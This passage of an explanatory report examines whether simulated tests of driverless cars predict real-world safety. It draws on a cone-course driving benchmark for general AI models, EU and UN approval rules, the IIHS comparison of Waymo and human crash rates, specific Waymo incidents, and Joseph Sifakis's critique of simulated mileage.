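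When simulated results are used to compare driving policies, they must rank the policies in the same order as tests on real roads would. If they are used as evidence of safety, the failure rate must match that of real vehicles. Engineers looking for faults need each simulated failure to be one that could happen in a real vehicle, which a correct ranking and overall failure rate don't guarantee.

In the model-car experiment, DAVE-2 passed the most tests with degraded images, followed by Chauffeur and then Epoch, both in simulation and on the physical track. With only three networks, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The simulator also exaggerated the differences between the networks. DAVE-2 passed 20 more tests than Epoch in simulation, but only six more on the physical track.

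### General AI models in a real Toyota

*DrivingBench*, by Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, uses a real car instead of a simulator. It tests general-purpose AI models, the kind people use for writing and programming, by having them drive a Toyota Corolla around a fixed course marked with cones. The model controls the steering, accelerator and brakes one command at a time, and a human supervisor is ready to brake.

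The score is how far the car gets along the course while staying within 4 metres of the centreline. A collision ends its progress. Each model has up to three attempts in one chat, so it can use what happened in earlier ones.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% |
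| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% |

GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, in 5 minutes and 22 seconds. This is impressive for a model that was not built to drive, because it had to interpret real camera images and cope with the delays and steering of a real car. It may have improved from 49% to 100% because it learned from its first attempt, but with only two attempts the improvement could also be chance. Both attempts used the same course, so the result does not show how the model would do on a different one.

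The car covered about 135 metres at an average of 0.4 metres per second, slightly slower than ALVINN's first drives in 1989. Astra issued 24 commands, about one every 13 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 180 metres in that time, so a model that responded this slowly could not react in time to a child stepping into the road.

Researchers can test an unproven model in a real car without much danger if they keep the speed low and have a supervisor ready to brake. The test can show whether the model perceives the course correctly, gives sensible commands and corrects its mistakes, but not how it would handle traffic. If the supervisor brakes, the test also can't show whether the model would have stopped in time. A few attempts on one course reveal almost nothing about rare failures.

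DrivingBench avoids errors in simulated images and vehicle motion, but a cone course is still very different from a street. Researchers could also use DrivingBench to test simulators by building a virtual copy of the course, running the same models through it, and checking whether they finish in the same order and leave the course in the same places.

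## Can simulated evidence show that a car is safe enough for the road?

A manufacturer in the European Union can use simulation to help get a driverless car approved, but under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), approval testing "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests on a track and on public roads, leaving out any outside the car's operational design domain.

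In these tests, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h, a cyclist dummy crosses at 15 km/h, and a vehicle ahead brakes hard to a stop. Another test checks that the car does not make an emergency stop for a manhole cover or a small branch. The authority chooses the speeds, positions and other values, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the car to the test.

One reason to keep physical tests, according to the University of York, is that simulation is less suited to finding problems developers have not thought of than to showing that a system can handle known ones. A simulated wet road, for example, has only the effects that somebody programmed into it.

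### The UN's combination of evidence

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for such systems. One version is a global technical regulation that countries can write into their own laws. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

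Both versions combine five sources of evidence. Simulation can cover thousands of variations of a situation. Track tests use the car's own brakes and sensors, so they can reveal errors in the simulator. Road tests expose the car to unscripted traffic. An audit examines how the company looks for and corrects faults, and monitoring after launch can catch problems the earlier tests missed.

The manufacturer presents this evidence in a *safety case*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, defines this as a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The draft global regulation requires the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The EU regulation sets a lower standard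 because it compares the car's overall risk with that of all manually driven vehicles in similar service, including those with careless drivers.

The UN rules have no single pass mark. According to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This avoids a fixed set of scenarios that companies could tune their cars to, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

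Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a rule requiring manufacturers to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used to decide that they had covered the operational design domain. Assessors consider the coverage of simulation, track and road tests together. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it would benefit from a strict interpretation of the rule. But if manufacturers propose their own targets, one could test the same kind of car less thoroughly than another, and both could pass.

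Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. A proposed explanation of the rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow them to run these tests virtually, within the limits of the simulator. An assessor who uses the manufacturer's simulator could find mistakes in how the manufacturer ran or reported its tests, but would repeat any error in the simulator itself.

### What a simulator has to prove

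Before simulated results count in an EU approval, the authority has to examine whether the simulator is credible, based on five properties listed in the regulation. The table applies them to the example of a manufacturer that wants to simulate braking for pedestrians in the rain.

| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulator do, and what are the risks of relying on it? | It models wet tarmac but not raindrops on the camera lens |
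| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce real data? | Simulated stopping distances match those measured on a wet track |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound? | Nobody has confused degrees with radians, as in Bench2Drive's comfort metric |
| Usability | What training and experience do its users need? | The engineers know which settings make the results unreliable |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this car and its operational design domain? | It covers the speeds and streets where the car will drive |

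The result is a set of limits on how the manufacturer can use the simulator. If the simulator's braking model matches track data only up to 60 km/h, for example, the manufacturer cannot use the model as evidence about an emergency stop at 100 km/h. UN rules on driver assistance, where a person still supervises, have a similar annex.

It is harder to say how closely a simulation must match reality. In May 2026 regulators and industry representatives met to discuss virtual testing in other vehicle rules, using the text on automated driving as a model. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points they still had to agree on.

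A poor simulator can be accepted or rejected depending on how its accuracy is measured. In the model-car experiment by Stocco and colleagues, the car failed 29% of the tests on the physical track that it had passed in simulation, yet an assessor who compared only overall pass rates would probably have accepted the simulator. Credibility assessments should therefore compare simulated and physical results test by test.

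### The rules in December 2026

UN Regulation 185 can come into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The UN (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

The EU regulation has applied since 2022, but only to certain uses, such as driverless shuttles in a defined area, trips along a fixed route and automated parking. It also limited registrations to 1,500 per vehicle type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit in March, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h, a use where a mistake is likely to do the least harm.

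China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard builds on the global regulation, with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (Wang, 2026) adds that the standard introduces standardised test scenarios based on the UN's combination of test methods. Simulation is therefore part of the evidence in China too. Results are easier to compare under standardised scenarios than under targets that each manufacturer sets, but it is also easier to tune a system to standardised scenarios.

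The United States helped write the global regulation, and Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists the country among its supporters, but this does not make the regulation US law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

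US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal official has to approve a simulator or a safety case before a driverless car goes on the road. NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary. The agency began updating it in July 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists July 2027 as the planned end of the comment period. NHTSA can investigate a vehicle and seek a recall after something goes wrong, so the federal system depends heavily on evidence from the road.

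### Fifty million driverless miles

The best independent evidence of that kind is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers. It compared the crash rate of Waymo's driverless cars with that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

The comparison is difficult because Waymo must report even minor incidents to the federal government, while people often don't report a scraped bumper to anyone. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all Level 4 vehicles, including those with a safety driver, they put only 22% of crashes in the "reportable" or "maybe reportable" categories. They then divided the number of Waymo's driverless crashes in these two categories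 by its mileage, and compared that rate with police-reported crashes per mile for human drivers.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203. Allowing only for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

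The result depends little on how the researchers judged individual incidents. Even if they had wrongly left out half of the reportable crashes, Waymo's rate would be 2.56 per million miles, 37% below the human rate.

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure suggests that the rear-end collisions cautious policies suffer in log replay are weak evidence of what would happen in real traffic.

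Waymo had a lower crash rate than human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, but a slightly higher one in Austin. It was still testing in Austin at the time and had driven few miles there, so that result may be due to chance. A larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark. This could be because Waymo drove more at night or because its system performs worse in the dark.

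The study compares Waymo with the average driver, including people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, rather than with an attentive reference driver. The figures also combine minor and serious crashes. They cannot show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, because at the US average rate human drivers would have caused only about half a death over 50 million miles.

### Newer mileage, fewer details

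Waymo's fleet has since driven much farther, passing 200 million miles by August 2026 (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*). That is still short of the roughly 272 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's method would require, even with no deaths, to show that the fleet matches the 2025 US death rate. The total also combines miles driven by many software versions.

Tesla announced on 2 December 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether the total includes trips with a human supervisor, who may have prevented crashes, or testing before the paid service began.

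Ten million driverless miles would be enough for a rough comparison of ordinary crashes, because human drivers would have about 40 police-reportable crashes over that distance at the rate in the IIHS study. But to calculate Tesla's rate, researchers need to know how many driverless miles its cars have driven in each city. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and the IIHS could study Waymo only because Waymo publishes its mileage.

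The crash reports may also become less detailed. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew the reporting requirement for three years, but to require less from companies and focus on safety-critical information. Teoh and colleagues already consider their method unsustainable, because they had to read every incident description themselves and the number of incidents keeps growing.

### How much of the record is due to simulation?

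Waymo relies heavily on simulation, but many other things also affect its crash rate. Its cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, and use detailed maps. A separate onboard safety system checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block dangerous ones. Waymo also tests on closed tracks and chooses where its cars operate. Measuring how much simulation contributed would require comparing the fleet with a similar one developed without it, and no such fleet exists.

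A company could use its road record to test its simulator, though. Before launching in a new city, it could publish the crash rate the simulator predicts, then compare that with the actual rate a year later. If the predictions were close in several cities, that would be much better evidence for the simulator than a low crash rate on its own.

Waymo's record also provides no evidence about policies tested only on academic benchmarks. TransFuser v6 scores 95.2 on Bench2Drive, but it has no production vehicle, separate safety system or remote support staff. Teoh and colleagues limit their findings to the driverless vehicles they studied, so the results don't even apply to other companies' robotaxis.

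### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. The collision happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, according to the document opening NHTSA's investigation (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. The car had no safety operator in it, according to The Washington Times (2026).

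Waymo said in a blog post that its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It added that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The difference could prevent a serious injury, since an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

Waymo's advantage over the modelled human depends on a small difference in reaction time. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, the modelled human starts braking only about 0.3 seconds later than Waymo's car. A slightly faster human model would have removed much of the advantage.

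It also depends on how fast the modelled driver was going. Suppose this driver takes one second to start braking. If the driver approaches at 17 mph and hits the child at 14 mph, the child must have appeared about 9 metres ahead. A driver going 12 mph, with the same reaction time and brakes, would have stopped about 1.5 metres short of the child.

Waymo's comparison may therefore be right about how well the car reacted while leaving out whether it should have been going more slowly. That question is part of NHTSA's investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school with children around. Waymo could have addressed it with a second simulation in which the modelled driver also chose how fast to approach.

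### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after a Waymo car failed to stop for a bus in Atlanta the month before. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the fault.

School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo driverless vehicles continues following latest collision with student* reported that Waymo's cars were still passing school buses illegally in Austin, despite several attempts to correct their behaviour. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, opened its own investigation in January 2026.

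Stopped school buses are a common, predictable hazard with a well-known rule, and Waymo could practise that rule in its tens of billions of miles of simulated driving. Yet the fault reached public roads and persisted after the first fixes. A fix can work in every simulated version of a scene and still fail when the bus is at a different angle or another vehicle hides its lights. The public evidence does not show whether this happened in Austin.

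The IIHS comparison could not have revealed this fault, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone does not add to the crash rate. A company's cars could crash far less often than human drivers and still put children at risk at bus stops. Regulators therefore have good reason to require reports of serious traffic violations as well as crashes.

### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on verifying computer systems, argues that simulated mileage cannot prove a robotaxi safe. In the October 2026 interview *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, Xiao (2026) asked him about a US company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He called such a claim technically meaningless unless the company links those miles to real ones and states the weather, the road conditions and the vehicle's configuration.

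The 3/n formula gives reason to doubt the claim. Ten billion miles without an accident would put the accident rate below 0.0003 per million miles. Waymo's real cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, more than 4,000 times that rate. Other drivers caused many of those crashes, and the company may have counted accidents differently. But a simulator in which nobody crashes into the car lacks some of the dangers of real traffic.

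Sifakis's deeper objection is that no theory exists to show that tests of automated cars include every kind of dangerous situation. Engineers have established criteria for how much of an ordinary program their tests cover, such as whether the tests have run every branch. Without a comparable theory for automated cars, he sees no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

One estimate is that driving involves about 15 different manoeuvres. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they must also verify the combinations. With 15 manoeuvres, there are 3,375 possible sequences of three, before counting variations in traffic, road or weather.

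Research on driving benchmarks supports part of his case. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) found that four policies' results on the CARLA Leaderboard differed significantly from their results in a set of critical situations. The two evaluations used different methods to select test cases and assess risk. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues also complain that research on testing is too fragmented to show how much each method contributes.

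Sifakis advises Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing its own robotaxis, so he has a stake in the question. His standard may also be too strict. People rely on ordinary software when other evidence supports it, even though complete branch coverage does not prove that it is free of faults.

### The developers' reply

The strongest reply is that developers can measure how often a system fails without listing every way it could fail. A polling company can estimate an election result from a representative sample without knowing why people vote as they do. Likewise, if a developer tests a car on a representative sample of real driving, dangers that nobody thought of will appear in the sample about as often as they do on the road.

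Topan and colleagues at NVIDIA build their framework around this idea. They agree with Sifakis that simulation alone is not enough, and combine it with road tests and monitoring of customers' cars. They choose a simulator for each safety claim. They consider replaying recorded sensor data and counting false alarms enough to check whether a car brakes for no reason. For claims about collisions at intersections, they require a closed-loop simulator with realistic images and traffic that reacts to the car. They also measure the reality gap separately for each claim, since a simulator can be accurate enough for one but not for another.

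After the launch, data from customers' cars show whether the sample was representative and whether the predicted failure rates were right. The developers also look for groups of people who face an above-average risk. Topan and colleagues describe a car that is safer than human drivers overall but has most of its accidents with pedestrians in high-visibility vests.

This answers Sifakis's objection for fairly common events. The IIHS measured Waymo's crash rate precisely enough to be useful without any theory of coverage, which provides a scientific basis for a claim about ordinary crashes in those cities. But the cars had to drive 50 million miles among the public first, so this kind of evidence cannot justify the original decision to put them on the road.

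The reply is much weaker for rare and deadly events, because a representative sample of practical size contains few or none of them. Developers have to add some deliberately. NVIDIA's engineers take ideas from crash databases and research papers, then alter recorded drives by changing the car's speed, shifting another vehicle's timing or adding something that blocks the view. They still need to know whether they have chosen the right dangers, which is the coverage problem again. Developers can find the dangers they missed through monitoring, but only after cars have encountered them in traffic.
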